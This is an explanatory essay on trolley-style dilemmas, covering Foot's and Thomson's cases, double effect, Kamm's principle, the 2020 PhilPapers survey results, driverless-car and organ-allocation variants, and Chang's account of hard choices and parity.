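# Trolley-Style Dilemmas: How People Choose When No Answer Is Clearly Right, and Whether AI Systems Should Choose the Same Way

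## What is a trolley-style dilemma?

A trolley-style dilemma is a forced choice between harms, in which someone can save certain people only by harming others or leaving them to die. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley (tram) is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and a person standing by a switch can send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Moral philosophers have used such cases since 1967 to find out which principles lie behind people's judgments about killing and saving. Psychologists have used them in experiments since 2001, and engineers and lawyers took an interest when driverless cars became a prospect. Hallvard Lillehammer lists short films, television series and online games among the offshoots in *The Trolley Problem*, a volume of essays he edited. David Edmonds (2025) writes in *Thought experiment 10* that the puzzle has spread beyond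 universities and become a meme.

### Four cases with the same arithmetic

In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a version of the dilemma in which the lone person on the side track was the switchman's own child. The modern discussion starts with the English philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot wanted cases about adults and older children that would help clarify a dispute about the unborn. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters.

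Foot compared this case with one about a judge. Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless the court produces a culprit for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most people would be appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. She wanted to explain why the two cases seem so different.

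The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaces the judge with a surgeon, developing a remark of Foot's about killing a person for spare parts. Five patients will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he says no. The surgeon could cut him up anyway and save all five.

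Thomson also changed who controls the trolley. In her version, the brakes have failed and the driver has fainted, and a passer-by near the track sees a switch. The change matters because a driver who does nothing runs down five men with his own tram, so he kills somebody whichever way he goes. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, and the same is true of the surgeon if he leaves the young man alone. The bystander and the surgeon therefore face the same choice between killing one person and letting five die.

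The last standard case takes place on a footbridge. Thomson called it Fat Man, and Lillehammer traces it to her 1976 article. The trolley will pass under the bridge and hit five workmen on the far side. Only a very heavy weight on the track can stop it, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him onto the track, where the trolley would kill him, but the five would live.

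| Case | What the agent can do | Deaths if the agent does it | Deaths if not | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Steer onto the other track | 1 | 5 | Permissible |
| Bystander at the switch | Turn the trolley onto the side track | 1 | 5 | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Push a man into the trolley's path | 1 | 5 | Wrong |
| Transplant surgeon | Kill a healthy man for his organs | 1 | 5 | Wrong |

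The two columns of deaths are the same in every row of the table, but the last column varies. Anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters should give the same answer in every row, but few people do. Lillehammer therefore says that the trolley problem proper is a comparison, which arises when two cases involve the same harms but most people judge them differently. A single case is a trolley-style dilemma, but it is not by itself the trolley problem.

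Thomson's evidence for the last column came from conversation and her own judgment. She reports that everyone she had asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, that the surgeon may not operate, and that nobody may push the man off the bridge. She herself judged that the bystander may turn the trolley, but allowed that some people would feel more uneasy about him than about the driver. Later surveys with proper samples found the same contrast between the switch and the footbridge, though never unanimity.

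Her wording matters too. She asked whether turning the trolley is *permissible*. Some of the people she asked went further and said that the driver *must* turn it, while others disagreed and felt some discomfort at the idea of his turning it at all. Whether a person *would* turn it is another question, since someone can think an act is permissible but be unable to bring themselves to do it. The survey questions "Is it acceptable?" and "What would you do?" therefore measure different things, and their percentages may not match.

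In all four cases, the agent also knows exactly who will die under each option and has no other way out. Foot recognized that this was artificial. In real life, she wrote, the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram went by. Philosophers stipulate certainty so that nobody can avoid the conflict by hoping for the best, but this leaves some doubt about how far the answers apply when people can only guess at the outcome.

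### What the main principles imply for the bystander

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, judges outcomes by total welfare and counts everyone's welfare equally. The classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick) measured welfare as pleasure minus pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. For a simple consequentialist, one death is a better outcome than five, other things being equal, so the bystander at the switch must turn the trolley. The same reasoning seems to require pushing the man and cutting up the patient. Some utilitarians accept that conclusion, and others have amended the theory to avoid it.

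*Deontology*, from the Greek word for duty, is the view that duties or rights forbid or require some acts, even when violating them would bring a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts it with consequentialism. Deontologists share that opposition to consequentialism but disagree about whether the bystander may turn the trolley. Some hold that killing is always wrong. According to *The Trolley Problem*, a University of Colorado course handout, they must neither turn the trolley nor push the large man, even though the five die in both cases. Thomson, who reasoned from rights, concluded in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to. By 2008 she had come to believe that he may not.

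The narrower *doctrine of double effect* holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm intended as a means is not. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and Catholic moral theology gave it its traditional form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version with four conditions, which apply to the bystander's case as follows.

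- The act has to be good or at least neutral in itself. Moving a switch is neutral.
- The agent must not want the bad effect. The bystander does not want the workman dead, and would be delighted if he somehow jumped clear.
- The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. The five live because the trolley has left their track, and they would live just the same if the side track were empty.
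- The good must be large enough to justify allowing the harm. Five lives against one is the usual example of a sufficient margin.

So the bystander may turn the trolley. The third condition fails on the bridge because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man. The surgeon's plan fails in the same way, because he needs the young man's organs. These verdicts closely match the last column of the table, which is a large part of the doctrine's appeal. But some of its adherents who treat the ban on killing as absolute deny that double effect permits turning the trolley, and Foot herself had decided by the end of her article that a different distinction accounted for most of the difference between such cases.

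The doctrine of double effect permits the bystander to turn the trolley but does not itself require him to, whereas consequentialism makes turning it a duty.

### The psychologists' "utilitarian"

Much of the research in moral psychology calls the choice to sacrifice the one person in these cases "utilitarian" and the refusal to do so "deontological." The labels describe only the choice, not the reason for it.

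People can give the answer that experimenters score as utilitarian without reasoning as utilitarians. Foot gave that answer when she said without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet she wrote her article partly to show that people can reject the doctrine of double effect without concluding that they must always be guided by the size of the evil. A Catholic theologian who turns the trolley because the death is only a side effect would get the same score, and so would somebody who turns it on impulse.

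In a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some of the responses psychologists call utilitarian are only loosely related to what philosophers mean by the word. Even a response that does echo utilitarian thinking tends not to carry over to the person's other moral views. Classic utilitarianism requires impartial concern for everyone's welfare, to the point where buying new shoes instead of giving the money to a life-saving charity looks wrong. Willingness to push a man off a bridge is poor evidence of that concern. Joshua Greene, the psychologist whose brain-imaging work in 2001 did most to bring trolley cases into the laboratory, defends their value for research but also warns that translating the results into philosophers' categories can cause misunderstandings. When an experimenter reports that people or a computer program gave "utilitarian" answers,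 it is safest to assume only that they chose the smaller number of deaths.

### When a machine has to choose

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar devised a dilemma about a driverless car, now known as the tunnel problem. The car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child runs across the road, trips and lies in the lane. The car can either drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

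Counting deaths doesn't help here, because one person dies either way. The passenger is also directly involved, because the car is his and his life is one of the two at stake. Millar asked how the car should react and, separately, who should decide. He doubted that engineers have the moral authority to decide for the passenger. When the Open Roboethics initiative polled readers on the case, 64% said the car should drive on and 36% said it should swerve. Nearly half called the decision easy.

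In other car cases, the options again put different numbers of people at risk. Patrick Lin imagines a car on a cliffside road that meets a school bus in its own lane and could sacrifice its passengers to spare the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the switch case offers much guidance here, since Thomson's bystander has no special duty to anybody on either track, whereas a car's passengers may be owed one duty and pedestrians who never accepted the risks of driving another. The timing also differs, because the bystander makes a single decision on the spot, while a manufacturer that fixes how its cars respond decides long before any particular emergency and for every car it sells.

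Some medical dilemmas involve choosing whom to save without having to kill anyone. Suppose a hospital has one donated heart and two patients who will die without it, and uses a computer program to rank them. Nobody is cut up, as in Thomson's transplant case, and the patient who doesn't get the heart dies of his own illness. The closest case in the early literature is Foot's example of a scarce drug, in which one patient needs the whole supply to survive and five others could each live on a fifth of it. Foot thought the doctor must save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, disagreed. She said that their greater number is a good reason to help the five, but that a doctor who gives the drug to the one patient has wronged nobody, because none of the five could claim it was owed to him. With one heart and two patients, either choice saves one person,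 so the program has to rank them by something else, such as age, urgency or time on the waiting list.

A machine can face a trolley-style dilemma without controlling a car or a hospital queue. Researchers can describe any of these cases to a language model and record what it picks. Language models are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model's choice is hypothetical, but so is the choice of a student filling in a questionnaire.

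### Choosing and ought

What people choose, what machines choose, and what either ought to choose are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Surveys and experiments can establish what people choose, within the limits of their samples and wording, and tests can do the same for machines. If a language model diverts the trolley about as often as the public does, its choices resemble the public's, but this does not show that the public is right.

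Philosophers disagree about how much weight the public's verdict deserves. Thomson thinks a moral theory has to explain firm judgments about cases, so she counts the near-universal refusal to cut up the young man as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarians who would let the surgeon operate reply that moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and deserve no trust in one this strange. An answer for people also doesn't automatically apply to machines. Someone could consistently hold that a bystander may turn the trolley on the spur of the moment but that a company may not sell a million cars with the same choice built in.

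## Has anyone found a principle that settles the trolley cases?

No principle has won general acceptance. Philosophers have proposed many since 1967, and critics usually attack them by inventing cases in which they give answers that hardly anybody can believe. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, the American philosopher Frances Kamm (2013) describes how someone suggests a principle that fits a few basic cases, someone else thinks of a case it gets wrong, and a revised principle then meets another awkward case. Even if a principle fitted every case, we would still need a reason to think that the features it picks out matter morally.

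The search for a principle matters most to people who reject consequentialism. Many of them believe in what Kamm calls a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a greater good, which takes priority over that good. If the constraint rules out cutting up the surgeon's patient but allows the bystander to kill the man on the side track, its defenders need to explain exactly what it forbids.

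### Duties not to harm and duties to help

Foot based her own answer on the distinction between negative duties, which are duties to refrain from things such as killing and robbing, and positive duties, which are duties to help. She stretched the term "positive duties" to include acts of charity. She thought negative duties were generally stricter, so that a parent, for example, may not commit murder to get food for starving children, even though few duties to help are stronger than a parent's.

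The tram driver has a negative duty not to injure the five and another not to injure the one. He can't fulfil both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, by contrast, would have to injure an innocent man to help the hostages. The doctor with the scarce drug injures nobody and is only choosing whom to help, so Foot allows her to save the larger number.

The distinction also deals with blackmail. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless you torture one. If only the totals mattered, anyone could make it your duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. Foot argues that you may refuse, because the duty not to inflict injury is stricter than the duty to stop others from inflicting it.

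Thomson's bystander kills nobody if he leaves the switch alone, so Foot's distinction groups him with the surgeon and implies that he must let the five die. In 1985 Thomson thought this was plainly wrong. She also complicated the idea that killing five is worse than killing one. In her example, the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money, and he now repents. If he doesn't operate, he will have killed five people, and if he does, he will have killed only one. He still may not kill the healthy young man to save them. At best, then, the comparison applies only when both acts of killing are still in the future.

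Kamm objects to Foot's distinction with a case in which the driver can't steer but can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver would otherwise kill five, so Foot's reasoning seems to let him press it. Kamm thinks pressing it is as clearly wrong as the transplant. If she and Thomson are both right about their cases, Foot's distinction is too strict for the bystander and too permissive for the driver.

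### Double effect and the loop

The doctrine of double effect permits turning the trolley and forbids pushing the man, whoever the agent is. Foot gave it up because of a hospital case. Five patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect and would not help save the five, and the numbers are the same as at the switch. Yet Foot thinks the staff may not make the gas, and Thomson and Kamm agree with her. A defender of the doctrine can reply that saving five people is not enough to justify this death, but then has to explain why it is enough at the switch.

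Supporters of double effect also need a rule for when a harm is so close to what the agent aims at that it counts as intended. Foot retells a story about potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and might say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. That defense obviously fails, and supporters of double effect would agree, but Foot saw that a rule excluding it would be hard to state.

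The best-known challenge to the doctrine of double effect is the loop case. Thomson devised it against a related idea, Kant's ban on treating a person merely as a means, but it raises the same problem for the doctrine.

1. In the ordinary switch case the two tracks keep diverging. If the lone workman had vanished just before the bystander threw the switch, the five would still have lived. His being hit does nothing to save them.
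2. Now let the side track curve round and rejoin the main one, so that each branch leads back to the people on the other. If the trolley goes straight on, the bodies of the five will stop it before it reaches the one. If the bystander turns it, the lone workman, who is very heavy, will stop it before it reaches the five.
3. If he vanished in this version, the trolley would run round the loop and kill the five from behind. So the bystander needs it to hit him, much as the surgeon needs the young man's organs.
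4. The harm has therefore become a means to the rescue. The third condition of double effect fails, and the doctrine forbids turning the trolley.
5. Yet the only new thing is a piece of track beyond the place where the workman stands, and if the bystander turns the trolley it will never get that far. Thomson could not believe that this extra track makes a major moral difference.

Anyone who accepts the last step has to give up or amend the doctrine of double effect. Defenders can reject the step, and Thomson admits that some people feel more uneasy about the loop than about the ordinary case. Defenders can also say that the bystander needs the man in the way, not dead. But that reply allows the potholers' excuse again, since the surgeon could say that he needs only the organs. The loop is a serious objection to double effect, but the objection depends on a judgment much less firm than the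 one about the surgeon.

### Moving a threat without violating a right

Thomson concluded that the words "kill" and "let die" are too blunt to solve the problem, and that philosophers should look at *how* the agent kills and saves. She noted that the bystander saves the five by making what threatens them threaten one person instead, and that the steps he takes to do this do not themselves infringe any of that person's rights. In her view, saving more people does not by itself justify his action, because rights normally override gains in total welfare. But he may arrange for the trolley to kill fewer people, since it will kill someone whatever he does.

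Foot's judgment about the hospital case now holds, because the staff would create a new threat, the fumes. If fumes were already drifting from the building next door towards a room with five patients, Thomson thinks the staff may deflect them towards a room with one. The loop case isn't a problem either, because the bystander also redirects an existing threat.

On the footbridge, the trolley does come to threaten one man instead of five, so only the second condition can rule out pushing him. Thomson tests this by imagining that no harm follows. A bystander who turns the trolley does the workman no wrong if it somehow misses him, but shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Wobbling the handrail he is leaning on also fails the condition, because the agent's means include everything he must bring about for the plan to work, and the plan still requires toppling the man.

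Some rights are stronger than others, and here Thomson's judgments began to differ from other people's. Suppose the bystander can work the switch only by borrowing the workman's nail file without permission. People told her that he obviously may, and she accepted this, although she didn't find it obvious. She then imagined that a mayor has set out picnic tables for hospital patients on a disused side track and promised that no trolley will ever come down it. She thought the mayor himself plainly may not turn the trolley onto a patient eating lunch there, and was greatly surprised to find people who disagreed.

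Thomson herself stated a larger weakness. She did not find it clear why only moving existing threats should be exempt. Most of the argument for the exemption was that it fitted the cases, and Kamm describes one it doesn't fit. The five are sitting on a giant lazy Susan. Nobody can redirect the trolley, but a bystander can swing the five out of its way. Once they are safe, their weight sets off a rockslide that kills someone else. The rocks were threatening nobody beforehand, so Thomson's exemption doesn't cover them, but Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table for essentially the same reason that he may turn the trolley.

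### Kamm's refinement

Kamm looks at where the harm occurs in the chain of causes. As soon as the trolley leaves the main track, the five are safe from it. Kamm treats these as one change rather than as a cause and its effect. The death on the side track comes afterwards. In the lazy Susan case, too, the five are already safe when the rocks start to move.

The case is different if the driver uses a bomb to blow the trolley off the rails and a fragment kills a passer-by. The explosion comes first and causes both the rescue and the death. On the footbridge, the harm comes before the rescue, because hitting the man stops the trolley.

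Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm roughly allows a lesser harm that results from the greater good itself, from part of that good, or from something that amounts to achieving the good rather than causing it. It forbids harm that comes directly from a mere means to the good, as in the bomb case, and harm that is itself a mere means, as in the bridge case. Kamm suggests that the underlying moral difference is that one person takes the place of others as the victim in the permitted cases, while the agent subordinates one person to others in the forbidden ones.

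The principle probably permits turning the trolley in the loop case. Turning it frees the five from the original danger but creates a new one, that the trolley will come around the loop and hit them. Hitting the workman only prevents this new danger. But the principle would forbid giving the trolley an extra push only to make it reach him.

Kamm doesn't claim that her principle settles every case, and she gives a counterexample to it. The five are in the path of both a trolley and a runaway tractor. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one person on the side track and, on its way, press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems as permissible as in the ordinary case. But while the tractor is still coming, turning the trolley is not in itself saving the five, or even part of saving them, so the principle as stated gives the wrong answer.

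Readers may also doubt how much these later judgments can prove. Kamm thinks hospital staff may use a harmless gas that shifts the air currents so that germs drift over to another patient. Far fewer people are likely to have a firm opinion about that case than about the surgeon, from whom nearly everyone recoils.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley, the judgment that had made most of this work necessary. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) describes her as despairing of a solution and arguing that nobody needs one, because turning the trolley was never permissible.

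Thomson's argument gives the bystander a third option. He can do nothing, turn the trolley to the right and kill the workman, or turn it to the left, where he himself is standing. Thomson thinks that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not impose it on somebody else. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. He doesn't have to turn it to the left either, because morality doesn't demand that he give up his life for strangers, so he may let the five die. If the third option is removed, there is, in Thomson's words, which Kamm quotes, "no way in which he can decently regard himself as entitled" to impose on another person a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. The workman has no more duty to die for the five than the bystander has, and nobody has asked him whether he is willing to.

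If Thomson is right, a bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man, so there is no contrast to explain. Foot's distinction would also apply again. The driver must turn the trolley because he would otherwise kill five people, whereas the bystander would only let them die. Thomson thought people had been misled because throwing a switch seems a less drastic assault than a shove.

Kamm begins her reply by distinguishing between refusing to volunteer for a loss and imposing one on someone else. Suppose I have a life preserver that could save five people from drowning. I may keep it if I need it myself. If I don't, I may give it to the five rather than to one other person who is begging for it. I then let him bear a loss that I would not have accepted myself, and hardly anyone would call that wrong. Thomson could answer that I only let him die, while the bystander kills. That is true,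 but her argument would then depend on the difference between killing and letting die, and no longer on whether the bystander would accept the loss himself.

Her more damaging objection concerns the driver. Thomson's revised view relies on the rule that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. That rule would require the driver to press the button that topples the man off the bridge, which almost nobody who objects to pushing will accept. And if the driver may turn the trolley but may not topple the man, the original puzzle remains, only now about the driver. Peter Graham also argues in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* that Thomson's later position is mistaken, though he grants that every proposed solution is controversial.

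Thomson's conclusion may still have better support than she gave it. Kamm imagines a trolley heading for eight people. A bystander can send it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to take to rescue five others from a separate danger. Kamm thinks he should send it right, although the five he could have saved will die. If so, it is unclear why he may kill one person to save five in the original case. Kamm tentatively answers that people in the path of a trolley have a complaint about being hit that people who merely go without his help do not have.

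### Turn, push, and distrust the reluctance

A simple consequentialist needs none of this, and would turn the trolley, push the man and, in the case as described, operate. Consequentialists usually add that real surgeons should not operate, because they would often be wrong about the outcome and patients would stop going to hospital. That explains why it is good for people to feel horror at the idea, but it doesn't make the operation wrong in the imaginary case where nobody finds out and all five recover. Foot's tyrant is another problem for the theory, which implies that his threats would create duties to torture.

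Simplicity alone won't persuade someone who finds pushing abhorrent, so Joshua Greene and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer tried to show that the abhorrence is poor evidence. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer drew on Greene's brain-imaging work, which linked cases like the footbridge with stronger emotional responses. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people hurt each other by hitting and shoving, so it makes sense that humans evolved an immediate aversion to that sort of violence, but not to killing by flipping a switch, which wasn't possible then. Singer argues that it doesn't matter morally whether a killing uses a method that existed a million years ago, and that a feeling that depends on this should carry no weight. Greene made a similar case in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), and held that much deontological philosophy is an attempt to justify such reactions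 after the fact.

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument needs the premise that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which brain scans can't establish. People accept that premise by thinking about cases, the same method the argument is meant to discredit, and once they have accepted it, the scans add little.

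Berker also doubted that closeness separates the cases. He used a version of Kamm's lazy Susan case in which the bystander pushes the turntable and it rams into somebody standing beside it. The act is violent and close at hand, yet many people think it permissible. So the aversion Singer describes doesn't match what deontologists forbid.

A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this reply. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, people objected less to dropping the man through a trapdoor with a switch than to pushing him by hand. Most of them would probably agree that using a switch instead of one's hands makes no important moral difference, so they have a reason to distrust that part of their reaction. But many people, including Kamm, still object to the trapdoor, and none of the principles she or Thomson defends involves physical closeness.

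### What philosophers think now

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers around the world who publish in English about both cases, and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 7,685 people they invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The percentages for each answer combine respondents who accept it with those who lean towards it.

| Case | Wording of the question | Sacrifice the one | Don't | Other |
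|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?" | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Footbridge | "pushing man off bridge will save five on track below, what ought one do?" | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |

The survey asks what one *ought* to do, so anyone who shares Thomson's 1985 view that turning the trolley is optional has no natural answer to choose. Some respondents evidently noticed this, because "permissible" was among the most common words in the alternative answers they wrote in, according to PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, the survey's page for the switch question. Another 7.7% were undecided on that question, and 5.1% found it too unclear to answer.

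In the survey, 1,101 philosophers said they would switch and 382 said they would push, so at least 719 chose switching but not pushing. Many of them presumably think the two cases differ and would need a principle to explain why. At least 150 of the 532 respondents with some sympathy for consequentialism did not say "push."

Opinion has moved a little towards Thomson's later view. The PhilPapers survey found that the share against switching rose from 7.6% in 2009 to 11.9% in 2020 among comparable departments. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* lists this among the survey's largest shifts. The figures don't show why opinion changed, so her article may have had nothing to do with the shift.

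Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat such results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. But the lasting disagreement does count against the claim that the matter is closed. People who know the arguments well have had more than fifty years to settle on a principle and haven't, so anyone who bases a rule for a hospital or a car on one such principle is taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

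But people who disagree about principles can still agree about many cases. Foot, Thomson and Kamm never accepted the same explanation, yet all three condemned the transplant, and people can be right that an act is wrong before anyone has worked out why. A split among experts also doesn't prove that a question has no answer, since one side may be mistaken. On the switch case, 6.2% of the philosophers said that there is no fact of the matter.

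## What does it mean to say that a dilemma has no right answer?

Saying that a dilemma has no right answer can mean that both choices are acceptable, that neither is, or only that nobody can tell which one is right. The 6.2% of philosophers who said there is no fact of the matter about the switch rejected the last reading, but their answer doesn't show what they believe instead. The difference matters to the person at the switch, who has nothing to apologise for if either choice is acceptable but will owe somebody something whatever he does if both are wrong.

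The six readings below come mostly from Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*.

| Reading | Claim about the two options | What the chooser may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One may well be better, but the chooser can't tell which | Go by the evidence, at the risk of choosing wrongly |
| Equality | They are exactly as good as each other | Pick either, by a coin toss if that is convenient |
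| Vagueness | "Better" has no sharp boundary, and this case lies in the blurred area | Draw the boundary either way |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds between them | Take either, but not for a reason |
| Parity | They can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Genuine moral dilemma | The chooser ought to do each and can't do both | Neither, without doing wrong |

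Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that some authors call options "incommensurable" where others call them "incomparable," and some use the words interchangeably. Here, two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good, which leaves open whether they can be compared. Chang uses the word for something weaker, the lack of a common unit of measurement. No common unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a life, but the achievement obviously adds more. So the lack of a common unit doesn't by itself make a choice hard.

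### The small-improvement argument

People who can't decide between two options often say that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument is a way to check whether they are. In Chang's example, someone tastes a slice of apple pie (A) and a lemon sorbet (B) and finds neither tastier. She then adds whipped cream to the pie (A+), which definitely makes it tastier, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet.

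1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

All the comparisons have to be about the same thing, in this case how good something tastes to her at that moment. Otherwise, taping a banknote to the plate could count as improving the pie, and the argument would fail.

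The usual moral example comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving might help a much larger cause or achieve nothing. Suppose he can't say that either choice is better, and then learns that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks the student would still have no preference, and that seems right. If the two choices had been exactly balanced, this news would have made joining the better one.

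The argument contradicts *Completeness*, an axiom of standard decision theory which says that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Anyone who gives every option a single score assumes this axiom, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

### Changing the numbers on the track

To run the test on a trolley case, we have to improve one option and leave the other unchanged. Adding a sixth person to the main track doesn't work, because it makes leaving the switch alone worse.

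Suppose instead that there are five people on the main track and three on the side track. Turning the trolley (A) kills three, and leaving it alone (B) lets five die. A bystander thinks hard and can't say either is better. Then he notices that one of the three is next to a gap in the wall and will jump clear if the trolley comes. Turning it (A+) would now kill only two, while B hasn't changed. If he is still torn, A and B were not equally good.

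Many people would reject step 1 because they would not be torn. A simple consequentialist prefers three deaths to five, and someone who accepts Thomson's later view won't turn the trolley onto three people, two or one. The argument applies only to someone who cares about both the number of deaths and not killing, and who has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

Even for that person, a whole life is a large improvement and may well decide the matter. This wouldn't show that A and B were equal, since a smaller improvement might have left him undecided. Suppose, then, that turning the trolley would kill three people and break a fourth person's wrist, and that the improvement is to spare the wrist. If the bystander had judged the options exactly equal, this should be enough to make him turn the trolley, so that three people die rather than five. It is hard to imagine it settling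 the choice for anyone who was really torn, so exact equality is a poor description of his predicament.

A small improvement might also fail to move him for other reasons. He may not know which option is better, in which case learning about a wrist won't help much. He may also be concerned about fairness. Suppose two strangers are drowning, you can save only one, and one of them is wearing an expensive watch. Saving him saves the watch as well, but choosing him for the watch would be unfair to the other man, even if their lives count the same. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the outcome with the watch is better and that fairness is a separate consideration. But then refusing to be swayed by the watch is no evidence that the two rescues weren't equally good without it. This problem doesn't arise with desserts and careers, where the same person benefits either way, but it does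 in trolley cases, where the choice determines who lives and who dies.

### Blurred, incomparable or on a par

If a torn bystander is neither ignorant nor facing equal options, another explanation is vagueness, which the British philosopher John Broome defends. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe his example of comparing Stonehenge with a long row of churches, ordered from most to least impressive. The first churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the last are less impressive, but somewhere between them is a zone where it is indeterminate which is more impressive. We could line up trolley cases in the same way, with more and more people on the main track. Someone might be sure that he shouldn't kill one person to save two and sure that he should do it to save a million, but find no exact number at which the answer changes. In the middle of the row, adding one person to the main track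 would leave him in the indeterminate zone, as the small-improvement test would lead us to expect.

Chang objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If what you should do is indeterminate, you can reasonably settle it any way you like, as you might decide for some purpose that a man with a certain amount of hair counts as bald. That doesn't seem to describe the choice Sartre's student faces. But Chang's objection depends on the assumption that a question must be substantial if it feels substantial, and a supporter of the vagueness view could say that the student is agonising because so much depends on an unsettled boundary.

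Another explanation is that the options can't be compared at all. Chang argues against concluding this too quickly, using an example that Laitinen and Sahlgren retell. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a hopeless composer, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, so sculptors can be compared with composers. If it's hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, the difficulty must lie in comparing those two artists in particular. Similarly, anyone who would turn the trolley to save a million people accepts that the options in a trolley dilemma can be compared, even if they find it hard when fewer lives are at stake.

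Chang also thinks nobody can choose rationally between options that really are incomparable. They can only "plump" for one, as Sartre thought his student had to. The philosopher Joseph Raz disagrees. He says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. Chang replies that if the desire mattered, it should have counted when the fruits were first compared, and the pear would have come out better. If it didn't matter, bringing it in later changes the question.

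Her own proposal is *parity*, a fourth way in which two options can compare. She thinks of the difference between them as having a size and a direction. When one option is better, the difference favours that option. When they are equally good, the size is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. She suggests this happens when two things are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. For example, one essay may deserve a B because it is original but badly developed, and another because it is sound but dull, without the two being equally good.

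Two options can both be on a par with a third even when one of them is better than the other. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, for example, but both are on a par with the sorbet. A large enough improvement to the pie would still make it better than the sorbet.

When the reasons for two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. If the student commits himself to his mother's needs, they give him most reason to stay. Another student in the same position might commit himself to the war and have most reason to go. A student might also drift, taking the easier path without committing to either option, which Chang also counts as rational.

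This account fits careers, marriages and perhaps the student's choice better than it fits the switch case. A lawyer who commits herself to philosophy is mostly deciding what kind of life to lead. If a bystander commits himself to saving the larger number, the man on the side track will die, and he could fairly ask why the bystander's commitment should count against him. Chang accepts that nobody can create a reason to murder by willing it when the reasons already given rule murder out, but people disagree about whether those reasons also rule out killing the man on the track.

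### Perhaps we just don't know

Some philosophers think that in a hard choice one option is always better, or the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. Wang calls this view epistemicism, rejects it, and reports that only a minority holds it. He replies that Sartre's student would still find the choice hard if he knew exactly how much he could do for the Free French and exactly how his mother would fare without him. This rules out ignorance of the facts as the source of the difficulty, but an epistemicist can say that the student still doesn't know how much those facts matter.

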